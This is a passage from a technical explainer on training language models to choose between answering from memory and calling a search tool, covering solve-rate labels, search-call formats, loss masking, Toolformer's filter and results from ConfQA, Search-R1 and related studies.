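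Even if agreement matched accuracy exactly on average, one in ten of the answers that a model gives 90% of the time would be wrong. A model can also repeat the same false answer in all 20 samples, for instance because many of its training documents contain the same mistake. Agreement would then be 100% and the solve rate zero. Llama 3's probe targets these consistent errors, and finding them requires a reference answer.

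Asking the model how sure it is would take even less compute. Huang and colleagues had models give a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each answer. Higher scores mostly went with higher accuracy, but the scores were far too high. On CRAG, the answers that Llama-3.1-70B gave a score of 0.8 were right 33% of the time. Smaller models often gave higher scores than larger ones from the same family.

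The gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy varied with the type of question, and was widest on SimpleQA. It also varied with the fame of the subject, though not always in the same direction. On simple questions, stated confidence was more accurate for popular subjects, while on CRAG's more complex questions it was more accurate for obscure ones. A fixed correction, such as treating a stated 80% as 33%, may therefore work for one set of questions and fail on another.

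Asking a model to say whether it is "certain" or "uncertain" does not solve the problem. In *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) tested five models this way. On Natural Questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 51.0% of the questions incorrectly. It was certain but wrong on 36.7% of all questions, and uncertain but right on only 4.6%. If it had searched whenever it said it was uncertain, it would have searched for only 28% of the questions it got wrong.

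Ni and colleagues also tried prompts meant to make the models more cautious, one of which challenged the model's answer and asked again whether it was certain. With the ordinary prompt, ChatGPT said it was uncertain about 14% of its correct answers and 38% of its wrong ones, so its statements gave some indication of which answers were wrong. After the challenge, those figures rose to 96% and 84%, which means it expressed doubt more often about its correct answers. A developer who used those statements as training labels would have taught ChatGPT to search for almost everything it already knew.

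### Labels go stale

A label describes the model at the time of testing, but training then changes the model. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of questions their model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 of reinforcement learning to 24.3% at step 300. The increase could mean that the model had learned new facts from its training questions or had become better at recalling old ones. Either way, using labels from step 100 at step 300 would train the model to search for many answers it could now give without searching.

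Tang and colleagues therefore relabel as they train. They have the current model attempt each question several times with search and several times without, and assign one of three labels:

- "No search", if at least two attempts without search are correct.
- "Need search", if no attempt without search is correct but at least one with search is.
- "Undetermined", in all other cases.

The third label, "undetermined", covers questions that the model got right only once without search and questions that it never got right even with search. Tang and colleagues apply no search penalty to these questions, so the label does not push the model toward or away from searching.

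With a model of 3 billion weights, this method averaged 45.8% accuracy on seven question sets. When Tang and colleagues fixed the labels before training, accuracy was 42.8%. The comparison supports relabelling, but other small changes had effects almost as large. Accuracy fell to 43.1% when the method required one correct attempt instead of two, and to 43.7% when it required three. Some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

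Lin and colleagues deal with the problem by postponing the labels until they have trained the model to answer questions both with and without search. They then measure solve rates and train the decision to search. This second stage leaves the model's accuracy from memory about the same. A version that trained everything together and relabelled at every step did slightly worse, by 0.8 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of search-decision F1. Constant relabelling may therefore be unnecessary if the labels come after the model's knowledge has settled. A developer who later retrains the model or moves to a new version has to measure solve rates again.

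### Facts that change

Some labels become wrong even if the model stays the same, because the world changes. Suppose a model names the head of a government correctly in all ten samples. The solve rate is 1, so the question gets the label "answer". If someone else takes office after the next election, the same answer will be false, but the model will give it as reliably as before. The solve rate measures how often the model's answers from memory match the answer key, and both may be out of date.

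Questions of this kind need a separate rule that ignores the solve rate. The system designed by Huang and colleagues always uses retrieval for questions that require up-to-date information, however confident the model is, and relies on the model's judgement of its own knowledge only for questions with static answers. Meta taught Llama 3 a similar rule with synthetic prompts about events after the end of its training data, which the model cannot know about.

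Unlike what a model knows, how quickly an answer changes is the same for every model, so a fixed dataset can record it. CRAG sorts its questions into those with static, slow-changing, fast-changing and real-time answers. A model clearly needs to search for a share price but not for the author of *Middlemarch*. Slow-changing answers are harder to judge, because a company may keep the same chief executive for ten years or replace them the day after the model's training data ends.

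Most of the experiments avoid this difficulty. Huang and colleagues tested their method on 642 static questions from CRAG and left out those with changing answers. Lin and colleagues, Gul and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues had their models search a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. A search of such an old copy can return an older answer than the one in the model's memory, and the newer answer would count as wrong under an answer key from the same period.

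## Writing the training examples

Supervised fine-tuning needs a complete response for the model to reproduce, not just a label such as "answer" or "search", so the developer turns each labelled question into a worked example. The response gives the answer immediately if the model knows it, and otherwise begins with a search.

In his lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, asked Falcon-7B, an older open model, about "Orson Kovats", a name he had made up. In three attempts, the model described him as a science fiction writer, a character from a 1950s television series and a former minor league baseball player. Karpathy blames the training examples, in which every "Who is...?" question had a confident answer because the people who wrote them either knew who the person was or looked them up. The model learned to answer in the same confident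 tone but had no way to look anyone up.

Karpathy first suggests adding examples in which the correct response is "I don't know", using only questions the model gets wrong when tested. His second suggestion, which he considers much better, is to replace "I don't know" with a search. He compares knowledge in the weights to a vague memory of something read a month ago, and text in the context window (everything the model can currently read) to working memory, which is where a search puts the fact. He estimates that a few thousand examples are enough, because pretraining has already taught the model what a web search looks like. He offers no experiment to support this number, but it is close to the roughly 6,000 demonstrations that OpenAI collected for WebGPT.

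### A matched pair

Karpathy also tested Mistral-7B on the Czech ice hockey goaltender Dominik Hasek. The model answered "Buffalo Sabres" all three times it was asked which team Hasek played for. Hasek won two Stanley Cups, but the model was wrong every time it was asked how many, saying four in one attempt and none in another.

The table turns these questions into two training examples. The wording is invented, but the facts about Hasek are real.

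| Piece | Question the model knows | Question it does not know | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | Today is 5 December 2026. You can call search(query), which returns passages from the web. Cite the results you use. | The same | No |
| Question | Which NHL team did Dominik Hasek play for in 1998? | How many Stanley Cups did Dominik Hasek win? | No |
| Reasoning (optional) | He was Buffalo's goaltender at the time. No search needed. | I don't reliably remember how many he won, so I should look it up. | Yes |
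| Search call | None | search("Dominik Hasek Stanley Cup wins") | Yes |
| Returned results | None | Result 1: Hasek won the Stanley Cup with the Detroit Red Wings in 2002 and again in 2008. | No |
| Answer | He played for the Buffalo Sabres. | He won two, both with the Detroit Red Wings, in 2002 and 2008 (result 1). | Yes |

Both questions are about the same player, so the model can't get them right by learning to search whenever a question mentions ice hockey or a Czech name. It has to use whatever internal signal distinguishes facts it can recall from facts it can't.

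The system message, which the developer places before the conversation, describes the tool and gives the date. The date helps the model judge whether a fact may have changed since its training. The system message should be identical in both examples, because if the tool appeared only in examples that use it, the model could learn to search whenever a tool is listed. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, apart from the description of the tools, training data for tool use look much like other post-training data.

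The reasoning is optional. It lets the model consider what it knows before it answers or searches, but it makes every response longer, including those that need no search. If an example includes reasoning, that reasoning has to agree with the label. An example with "I'm not sure" followed by an answer from memory would teach the model to answer from memory even when it is unsure.

For a question the model can already answer, the safest answer to train on is one the model itself gave during testing. Erbacher and colleagues keep each correct answer exactly as the model wrote it and replace only the wrong ones. The examples of answering directly therefore don't require the model to learn new facts.

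### Three ways to write a search call

The simplest format has no query at all. Erbacher and colleagues build each training response with the rule

response = the model's own answer, if it is correct; otherwise, a fixed search sequence

The model learns only to choose between answering and signalling that it needs help. The surrounding software would have to write the query, most simply by copying the user's question. That works for "How many Stanley Cups did Dominik Hasek win?" but not for a follow-up such as "And how many did he win with Buffalo?", which omits Hasek's name. The examples also contain no search results, so the model gets no practice reading them.

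In *Search-R1*, the model writes its query between search markers in the middle of its reasoning. The returned text (up to three passages) and the final answer each have their own markers. If the model writes neither a valid search nor an answer, the software adds the sentence "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." A response can contain at most four steps, each a search, an answer or a failed attempt.

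This format supports questions that need several searches. In one published example, the question is where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born. The model first searches for the fragrance and finds that it belongs to Britney Spears. It needs that result to write the second query, which returns her birthplace, McComb, Mississippi.

Commercial chat models usually have a more structured format, with the call and its results in separate messages. In the version described in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation, a line in the system message switches on Brave Search, and other lines give the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff date. To search, the model writes a tool-call marker, a short piece of code containing the query, and an "end of message" token, which signals the software to return a result. The software returns the result in a message with its own role, and the model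 closes its final answer with a different token, meaning "end of turn". A training example with the wrong closing token could teach the model to end its turn after a search call, or to request a result after it has already answered.

OpenAI (2025) documents a more elaborate version for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. The browser tool has functions to search, open a result, and find text on a page. The model names the function in each call and writes the call in a reasoning channel, which users do not normally see. It writes the answer in a separate channel for the user. The tool description also includes instructions to cite pages by line number and to quote no more than ten words from a page. Messages from tools rank lowest when instructions conflict, so an instruction on a web page should not override one from the user.

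Here is the Hasek search in each format:

| | Search token | *Search-R1* | Llama 3.1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The call | A fixed sequence | Dominik Hasek Stanley Cup wins (between search markers) | brave_search.call(query="Dominik Hasek Stanley Cup wins") | {"query": "Dominik Hasek Stanley Cup wins"} (addressed to browser.search) |
| Who writes the query | The software | The model | The model | The model |
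| Where the results go | Not specified | In the same text, between markers | In a separate message | In a separate message |
| Repeated searches | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a model already has a search format, developers should normally keep it. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly in any format but its own. Small models may not handle the more complex formats well. Meta says that the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 can't reliably hold a conversation while tool definitions are in its prompt, and recommends the larger versions for conversations that include tools.

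### Leaving returned text out of the training signal

In the matched pair, the model writes the reasoning, the search call and the answer. The other pieces come from the developer, the user or the search engine. Loss masking restricts training to the model's own parts. Each token x_t gets a mask value m_t, which is 1 if the model should learn to write that token and 0 if it should not. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is then

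loss = − Σ m_t × log P(x_t | all earlier tokens) / Σ m_t

A token with a mask of 0 adds nothing to either sum. *POINTS-Seeker* (2026), a recipe for training search agents that handle images as well as text, sets m_t to 1 for reasoning, tool calls and answers, and to 0 for questions and returned results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, gives the same rule and warns that a masking bug can silently ruin a fine-tuning run.

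The model can still read the masked results. When it learns to write "He won two", the returned passage is among the earlier tokens in the formula, so training still teaches it to base the answer on the passage. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains agents to solve physical problems, explicitly distinguishes the loss mask, which determines which tokens the model learns to write, from the attention mask, which determines which tokens it can read.

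Training on returned text as if the model had written it causes several problems. First, the returned text can dominate the training signal. If a search example has 60 tokens written by the model and 500 tokens of returned passages, 89% of the tokens the model is trained on come from web pages. Training would then mostly teach the model to imitate web pages, and only a small part of it would teach when to search and what to ask.

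Training the model to predict the search results also teaches it to write them. After a query about Hasek, the model would learn to continue with a passage that looks like a search result, whether or not it knew the facts. Software normally prevents the model from writing its own results by pausing it at the end of each call, but if the pause fails, the model may invent a source and then cite it.

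Finally, training on the passages pushes the model to state facts it did not previously know. For Llama 3, Meta followed the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. If the model learns new facts, the labels could also become outdated.

Leaving the returned passages unmasked causes another problem in reinforcement learning, which makes all the unmasked tokens in a trajectory more likely when the reward is high and less likely when it is low. A wrong final answer would therefore make the model less likely to write those passages, even if they were accurate and the model had misread them.

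*Search-R1* measured the effect of masking during reinforcement learning. Its formula uses an indicator, I(y_t), that is 1 for a token the model generated and 0 for a retrieved token. The table shows the average share of correct answers over seven question sets:

| Model | With mask | Without mask |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.3% | 26.2% |

The larger model did better on all seven sets with the mask. The paper also describes the smaller model's improvement as consistent, but its figures show the unmasked version slightly ahead on MuSiQue (5.3% to 4.9%) and Bamboogle (10.4% to 8.8%). Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the gap there is two questions.

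This is good evidence for masking search results in reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence for masking them in supervised fine-tuning, which has no rewards to assign to the wrong tokens. Fine-tuning on unmasked search results is closer to ordinary pretraining on web pages. Schick and colleagues trained Toolformer with a standard language-modelling objective on text that included the tool results, and it still learned to use its tools.

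Some researchers think masking discards useful information. *ACC* (2026) calls it a "supervision blind spot", because returned text affects training only through the tokens the model writes afterwards. According to *ACC*, the model therefore never learns to combine evidence scattered across several results. This claim seems too strong, since the final answer is still a training target and often depends on several results. But the answer may be only a few tokens long, which gives the model little practice at combining evidence.

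*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) deliberately trains computer-terminal agents on the text their commands return. It uses 50,000 trajectories, in which terminal output makes up about 45% of the tokens, and compares methods that differ mainly in which tokens they mask. The argument for training on this output may not carry over to search. Terminal output depends on the command, so learning to predict it can teach a model what its actions will do, but a query about Hasek does not determine how a sports website will describe his career.

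### Who writes the examples

People can write the examples, as they did for WebGPT and LaMDA. Meta also used human annotators for Llama 3's tool use, but reduced their work by first training the model on synthetic examples. The annotators then compared two possible messages at each step, such as two search calls, and chose the better one, or edited it if both had serious problems. They could not edit the search results. They began with single tool calls, then moved on to conversations, and finally to tasks with several steps.

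People are good at judging whether a query is sensible or an answer fits the results, but whether a search was necessary should still be judged by the solve rate.

Human-written examples are also expensive. Lambert says that most modern tool-use datasets are synthetic or come from the models themselves. One option is to have a stronger model write the examples. *Don't Mask the Environment*, for instance, trained much smaller Qwen models on terminal trajectories that DeepSeek-V3.2 generated.

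If a stronger model writes the examples, it will answer some questions directly instead of searching, including some that the smaller model in training can't answer. Copying those answers would teach the smaller model to guess, which is also how Karpathy explains Falcon's invented biographies. The stronger model may also put facts into its queries that the smaller model hasn't learned, such as "Hasek Detroit 2002 2008 Stanley Cup". A developer can avoid the first problem by using the smaller model's solve rates to decide which questions get a search, and the second by rejecting queries that already contain the answer.

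The model being trained can also write its own examples. Llama 3 wrote tool calls for Meta's synthetic questions, software ran the calls, and the model then wrote answers from the results. Meta removed around 30% of these examples because the calls would not run or the format was wrong.

A training example can have a valid tool call and the correct format but still contain a bad answer. In one example in Meta's documentation, the user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the tool returns a forecast that names no city, but the answer describes the weather in Menlo Park. Training on this example would teach the model to add a detail that neither the user nor the tool supplied. The developer should therefore also check each final answer against the returned text and the answer key.

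### Toolformer's filter

Schick and colleagues found a way to select useful tool calls without an answer key. They started with ordinary web text and gave the model, GPT-J, a few examples of how to insert calls. Their procedure then had four steps:

1. Find positions in the text where GPT-J gives a relatively high probability to starting a call.
2. Have GPT-J write several possible calls at each position.
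3. Run the calls and collect the results.
4. Keep a call only if its result makes the text that follows easier for GPT-J to predict.

To measure the last condition, they calculated GPT-J's loss on the tokens after the call, counting the nearest tokens most. L⁺ is the loss when GPT-J can read both the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. They kept a call if

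L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold. Taking the lower loss for L⁻ guards against queries that give away the answer. If the query alone makes the next words easy to predict, L⁻ will be low and the result will earn little credit.

The filter uses only the five tokens after the call, weighted in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1. With natural logarithms, a score of 1 means the result makes these tokens about 2.7 times as likely on average. In one text, a question-answering tool gave the length of the Nile as 6,853 km just before the text stated the same figure. The score was 2.08, which means the result made the tokens about eight times as likely on average.

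The filter makes mistakes because it measures how predictable the text is, not whether the result is relevant. On a page that invited readers to "catch this fast train to success", GPT-J searched Wikipedia for "Fast train success" and got a passage about a song. The passage was useless, but the call scored 0.92, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 1 would remove it, along with many other examples. For Wikipedia search, 207,241 examples passed at 0.5, 60,974 at 1 and 13,944 at 2. Schick and colleagues suggest that a few bad calls may even help by teaching the model not to follow every result blindly.

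The filter uses GPT-J's own predictions, so it measures roughly how useful a search is to that model. But it does not check whether the text is true. If a web page contains a false claim and the search returns the same claim, the call will score well.

The resulting data also lack examples in which a second search builds on the first, because GPT-J generated each call independently. Schick and colleagues discarded every text in which no call passed the filter, so the data include no texts without a call, although most positions within each text have none.

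### What the collection should contain

The proportion of searches in the examples can affect how often the model searches. Erbacher and colleagues noticed this when they put 16 examples in Mistral-7B's prompt. If the examples contained many more searches than direct answers, or the reverse, the model's responses were just as lopsided, so the researchers used equal numbers of each. Fine-tuning probably has a similar effect, so that when the model has little sense of whether it knows the answer, it tends to search about as often as in the training examples.

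The loss formula can also change the balance. *POINTS-Seeker* adds up the loss over all the trained tokens in a batch and divides by the number of examples, so every trained token has the same weight. *TriPhysBench* uses the formula above, dividing by the number of trained tokens within each example, so each token in a short example has more weight. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of direct answers with 20 trained tokens and search examples with 60. Under the *TriPhysBench* formula, the token that begins a direct answer has three times the weight of the one that begins a search. On questions the model can't tell apart, it would learn to search 25% of the time instead of 50%. Developers who use this formula may need to add more search examples or give the decision extra weight.

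The search tool should be available in the examples where the model answers directly. Otherwise the model would never practise declining to use a tool that it has. Meta left the tools switched on in the system message for the easy questions it gave Llama 3.

Some of the questions that need a search should need more than one. Meta had Llama 3 write questions that required at least two tool calls, then answer them by alternating between reasoning and tool use. Unnecessary searches should be cut from these examples. In *Search-R1*'s trajectory about the fragrance Curious, the model had its answer after two searches but made a third to find the location of McComb, Mississippi. The paper presents this as self-verification, but as a training example it would teach the model to search for something it had just read. A developer who wants to limit over-searching should therefore remove the third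 search.

The model also needs examples in which a search fails. A query for "Hasek cups" might return pages about Jaroslav Hašek, the Czech novelist. A good response would recognise the mistake, add "Dominik" and "Stanley Cup" to the query, and search again. Meta's annotators worked on cases like this, in which a tool call did not give a satisfactory answer. The poor first query can have a mask of 0, so the model learns to recover from such queries without learning to write them.

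Some questions cannot be answered by searching. A developer can identify them by running several searches for each question and checking the answers. If every search fails, the training example should end with a statement that the model searched and could not find the answer. A model trained only on successful searches is likely to give an answer after every search, however poor the results.

In the remaining cases, the model has no search tool. A developer can copy the Stanley Cup example, delete the tool from the system message and replace the response with "I don't know how many he won." Meta similarly varied the system messages in its synthetic data to teach Llama 3 to use tools only when they were switched on. Without such examples, a model that has learned to search for unknown facts may write a search call that no software will run, or go back to guessing.

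## Supervised fine-tuning and its results

Fine-tuning a model on labelled examples of direct answers and searches sharply reduces its false answers. The model also stops directly answering some questions it used to get right, so its overall accuracy depends on how often its searches succeed.

### A search token and a small adapter

Erbacher and colleagues published the simplest complete recipe in 2024, using T5. It has three steps:

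1. Fine-tune T5 to answer a dataset's training questions from memory.
2. Run it on further questions from the same dataset, and replace each wrong answer with a fixed search token.
3. Fine-tune it again on the resulting mixture of answers and search tokens.

For the third step they mainly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter. The adapter adds a correction to some of the model's weight matrices, and each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so there are few numbers to learn. They also tried updating all the weights. The table shows the results for T5-Large, the smaller of their two versions, on Natural Questions:

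| Version | Correct | Wrong | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second fine-tuning | 27.3% | 72.7% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned with an adapter | 21.3% | 16.6% | 62.0% |
| Fine-tuned on all weights | 15.7% | 7.1% | 77.2% |
| Perplexity threshold, no second fine-tuning | 18.6% | 8.9% | 72.5% |

The adapter version kept 78% of the correct answers and removed 77% of the wrong ones. Prompting did not produce comparable results, since the prompted Mistral-7B answered "I don't know" to 94.65% of the same questions.

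The last row is a more demanding comparison. This version searches whenever the perplexity of the model's own answer, which measures how improbable the answer is under the model's token probabilities, is above a threshold. On the F1 measure that Erbacher and colleagues use, the threshold scored 67.7 and the adapter 65.0. With the larger T5, the adapter scored slightly higher, at 66.1 to 65.4. The second fine-tuning therefore did little to make the decision more accurate, although it means the developer doesn't have to read token probabilities.

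The stated objective also fits the method poorly. Erbacher and colleagues aimed to minimise the probability of a search plus λ times the probability of a wrong answer, with λ set to 1. The penalty for an error is then no larger than for a search, so answering from memory is always at least as good as searching. But they label a question for search whenever the answer from memory is wrong, which makes sense only if λ is above 1.

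They ran no actual searches. Instead, they calculated the final accuracy for different search success rates. If a share r of the searches leads to a correct answer, then

accuracy = 21.3 + 62.0 × r

With r = 0.5, accuracy is 52.3%. With r = 1 it is 83.3%, because the model still answers 16.6% of questions wrongly without searching.

According to the formula, the fine-tuned model beats the original's 27.3% once r exceeds 6.0/62.0, or about 10%. A model that searched for every question with the same success rate would score 100 × r, which is higher than the fine-tuned model's score when r is above 56%. At r = 0.85, always searching gives 85% and the fine-tuned model 74%. The fine-tuned model makes 38 fewer searches per 100 questions but gets 11 fewer right, a good trade only if avoiding one search is worth more than 0.29 correct answers.

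### ConfQA and the instruction to answer only if confident

Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to Llama-3.1-70B. They call the fine-tuned model ConfQA, and the system that adds retrieval to it ConfRAG. The training set has about 3,000 questions from DBpedia, divided equally among popular, moderately popular and obscure subjects. Each question is about a single attribute of one person, place or thing. The target is the reference answer if Llama answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, and "I am unsure about the answer" otherwise. During both training and use, the system message includes an instruction to answer only if confident.

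Training takes one epoch, a single pass through the examples. In a trial with 27,000 questions, the best results came after about 100 steps, or about 3,200 examples on the hardware used, which is in line with Karpathy's estimate. Longer training could cause overfitting.

Huang and colleagues compared ConfQA with their own versions of two similar methods. In *R-Tuning* (2023), the model answers every question and then adds that it is sure or unsure, and software discards the unsure answers. In IDK, a question counts as known only if the model answers it consistently, here in at least four of five attempts. The table shows results on 600 new DBpedia questions. The last two columns show estimated results if the unanswered questions were searched and 50% or 85% of the searches succeeded.

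| Model | Correct | No answer | Wrong | Correct with searches, 50% succeed | Correct with searches, 85% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 52.0% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 63.0% | 70.7% |
| ConfQA | 31.5% | 63.3% | 5.2% | 63.2% | 85.3% |
| *R-Tuning* | 24.5% | 67.8% | 7.7% | 58.4% | 82.1% |
| IDK | 17.0% | 81.5% | 1.5% | 57.8% | 86.3% |

ConfQA cut wrong answers from 26.0% to 5.2%, but correct answers also fell, from 52.0% to 31.5%. If each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, the score rises only from 26.0 to 26.3, so the training gains very little without a search tool. When half of searches succeed, ConfQA is no more accurate than the original Llama searching only when it declines to answer, and it makes nearly three times as many searches. Its advantage appears when searches succeed more often. IDK overtakes it only when about 80% of searches succeed.

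*R-Tuning* does worse than ConfQA on all three counts. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because R-Tuning's training text includes the true answer even where the model had given a wrong one.

Much of ConfQA's caution depends on the instruction. When Huang and colleagues removed it at the time of use, the model was unsure about 33.5% of the questions instead of 63.3%, and answered 49.0% correctly and 17.5% wrongly. The model would be more accurate without the instruction if its search engine succeeded less than 59% of the time. The instruction also matters in training, since a model trained without it and given it only at the time of use answered 13.8% of the questions wrongly.

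*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more extreme case. Only half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers tested the model without that instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. A developer should therefore keep the training instruction in the finished product's system message.

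### How much time ConfRAG saves

For a question whose answer does not change over time, ConfRAG starts ConfQA and the retrieval system together. If ConfQA gives an answer, the software stops the retrieval and returns that answer. If ConfQA is unsure, the software waits for the retrieval system's answer. (The paper's introduction has this the wrong way round.)

Huang and colleagues tested the system with real search services on the static questions from CRAG. ConfRAG answered 62.3% correctly, compared with 61.1% when the system always used retrieval. They report that ConfRAG cut the median response time from 1,900 to 1,278 milliseconds and the 90th percentile from 2,780 to 1,955. On SimpleQA, where ConfQA was unsure about 93.1% of the questions, the median fell by only 98 milliseconds.

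These times appear to be calculations and not measurements. ConfQA answered 43.8% of the CRAG questions itself, and the median for answers from memory was 480 milliseconds. Weighting the two medians by those shares gives

0.438 × 480 + 0.562 × 1,900 = 1,278

The same weighting reproduces all four of ConfRAG's reported times. But a weighted average of two medians is not the median of the combined responses, so the 622-millisecond saving is better read as a rough average. The saving on slow responses is probably smaller than reported, because nearly all of the slowest tenth would involve retrieval. That puts the true 90th percentile at about the 82nd percentile of retrieval times, which is likely to be well above 1,955 milliseconds.

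Starting both systems at once saves time but may not save money, because the search request may already have gone out when the software cancels it. To avoid paying for unneeded searches, a developer would have to wait for ConfQA before starting retrieval. By the same rough calculation, the average time on CRAG would then be about 1,550 milliseconds, still less than retrieving every time. Huang and colleagues put the reduction in retrievals at over 30% in their abstract and at 5–19% in their results. ConfQA answered 36.7% of the DBpedia questions itself.

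### A band of uncertain questions

ConfQA's labels divide questions into known and unknown on the strength of a single answer. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, add an "uncertain" band between the two, for questions that a model gets right only some of the time. Whether the model should search for these depends on the price of a search, which they include in their score:

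utility = accuracy − α × share of questions searched

For search, they set α to 0.4. This is the decision rule's points system with no penalty for errors and a 0.4-point deduction for searching.

Developers place each question on a scale by either its solve rate or the agreement among the model's sampled answers, then train the model in one of two ways. In implicit training, they choose a cut-off on the scale and train the model to make a search call for every question below it. The model decides whether to search in one step, but if the price of searching changes, developers have to choose a new cut-off and train the model again. In explicit training, the model learns to write an answer with a confidence score, and software runs a search if the score is below a threshold. Developers can change the threshold at any time, but the model has to write an answer even to questions that will need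 a search.

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 TriviaQA questions for two epochs and tested it on 11,313 others. The trained versions below learned from solve rates.

| Version | Correct | Searched | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 62.5% | 0% | 62.5 |
| Always searches | 95.8% | 100% | 55.8 |
| Prompted to search if uncertain | 89.5% | 78.0% | 58.3 |
| Searches if sampled answers disagree | 87.3% | 45.7% | 69.0 |
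| Implicit training | 91.1% | 42.3% | 74.2 |
| Explicit training | 82.9% | 29.7% | 71.0 |

Implicit training nearly halved the number of searches and slightly raised accuracy compared with prompting. The prompted model searched about equally often whatever its chance of being right, while the trained model searched less as that chance rose. Implicit training scored only 67.0 with labels based on agreement, which supports using an answer key instead.

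The gain was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B. The best trained version scored 68.2, compared with 67.0 for searching when sampled answers disagreed. The trained model still has a practical advantage, since it does not need to answer each question several times before deciding whether to search.

The search results in this experiment were unrealistically good because Xu and colleagues kept only passages that contained the correct answer, then used ChatGPT to remove irrelevant ones. In real use, the correct answer isn't available for filtering results, so the 95.8% for always searching is close to an upper limit.

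Worse search results would lower every score in the table that depends on searching, but they would strengthen the case for training over prompting. If 95.8% of each version's searches succeeded, the trained model's answers from memory were right about 88% of the time and the prompted model's about 67%. At those accuracies, if only 60% of searches succeeded, the trained model would score about 76% and the prompted one about 62%, widening the gap from 1.6 points to 14.

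The ranking also depends on α. With these search results, always searching has a higher utility than the implicitly trained model if α is below 0.08, although a developer with an α that low would choose a different cut-off for the training labels.

### Why the target for an unknown question should be a search

A developer could instead train the model on the true answer to each question it gets wrong, in the hope that it will learn the fact. Huang and colleagues tried this with the same 3,000 questions. Before training, Llama with the confidence instruction answered 47.0% of the test questions correctly and 26.2% wrongly, and gave no answer to 26.8%. After training only on true answers, it left just 2.8% unanswered, but almost all of the additional answers were wrong. It answered 48.0% correctly and 49.2% wrongly.

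Training a model on facts it doesn't know can also make it worse at recalling facts it does know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions made from Wikidata. They called a fact unknown if the model never produced it under ten different prompts, using either greedy or sampled decoding. Their training sets were the same size but had different shares of unknown facts.

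The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 epochs it had memorised everything, and its accuracy on new questions was lower the more unknown facts the set contained. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

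K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning an unknown example lowers accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raises it. When every training example was unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 epochs. On the facts the model had originally known best, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

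Gekhman and colleagues also found that accuracy fell, though by less, on types of question that were not in the training set. For example, training on questions about where places are could cause errors on questions about who founded a company. They conclude that the model probably learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge does not support.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the effect in small open models, where accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from its peak. They then taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

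The model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million realistic names, but by no more than 4 points after training on a million codes. Both kinds of example train the model to state a fact it did not have, so a general habit of guessing should have done equal harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model place Milan there too.

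This is strong evidence about how models lose known facts, but it does not rule out a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues tested the model only on questions it could originally answer, and a habit of guessing would appear mostly on questions it could not answer. Llama almost entirely stopped admitting uncertainty, which suggests that the habit is real.

Two changes to training reduced the interference. One was to update only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Accuracy on known facts was then 93.1%, compared with 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, but the model learned only 1% of the unknown facts. The other was self-distillation, which penalises changes in the model's output probabilities relative to an earlier copy of itself. With self-distillation, the model learned the new facts and lost only about 2 points of accuracy on known ones. Updating only the attention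 layers looks well suited to search training, where the model learns a format rather than new facts, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test it on search calls.

The simplest protection is to leave the unknown fact out of the target. Gekhman and colleagues did this by replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half of the training questions were unknown, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 43.0% at the best stopping point and 38.8% after 50 epochs. With the replaced answers, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered at both points. But at the best stopping point it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got 36.3% of all questions right, compared with 43.0% from ordinary training. Replacing the answers with a search call instead also keeps the unknown fact out of the target, and it gives the system a chance to answer the 41.3% of questions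 that the model declined to answer.

*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026) seems to show that this kind of training barely works. The study used the model Pythia, whose pretraining documents are public, and labelled a question answerable if one of those documents contained the answer. Fine-tuning Pythia to answer the answerable questions and refuse the rest raised its F1 score from 30.8 to 39.8, and *R-Tuning* raised it to 40.1, but the models still rarely refused.

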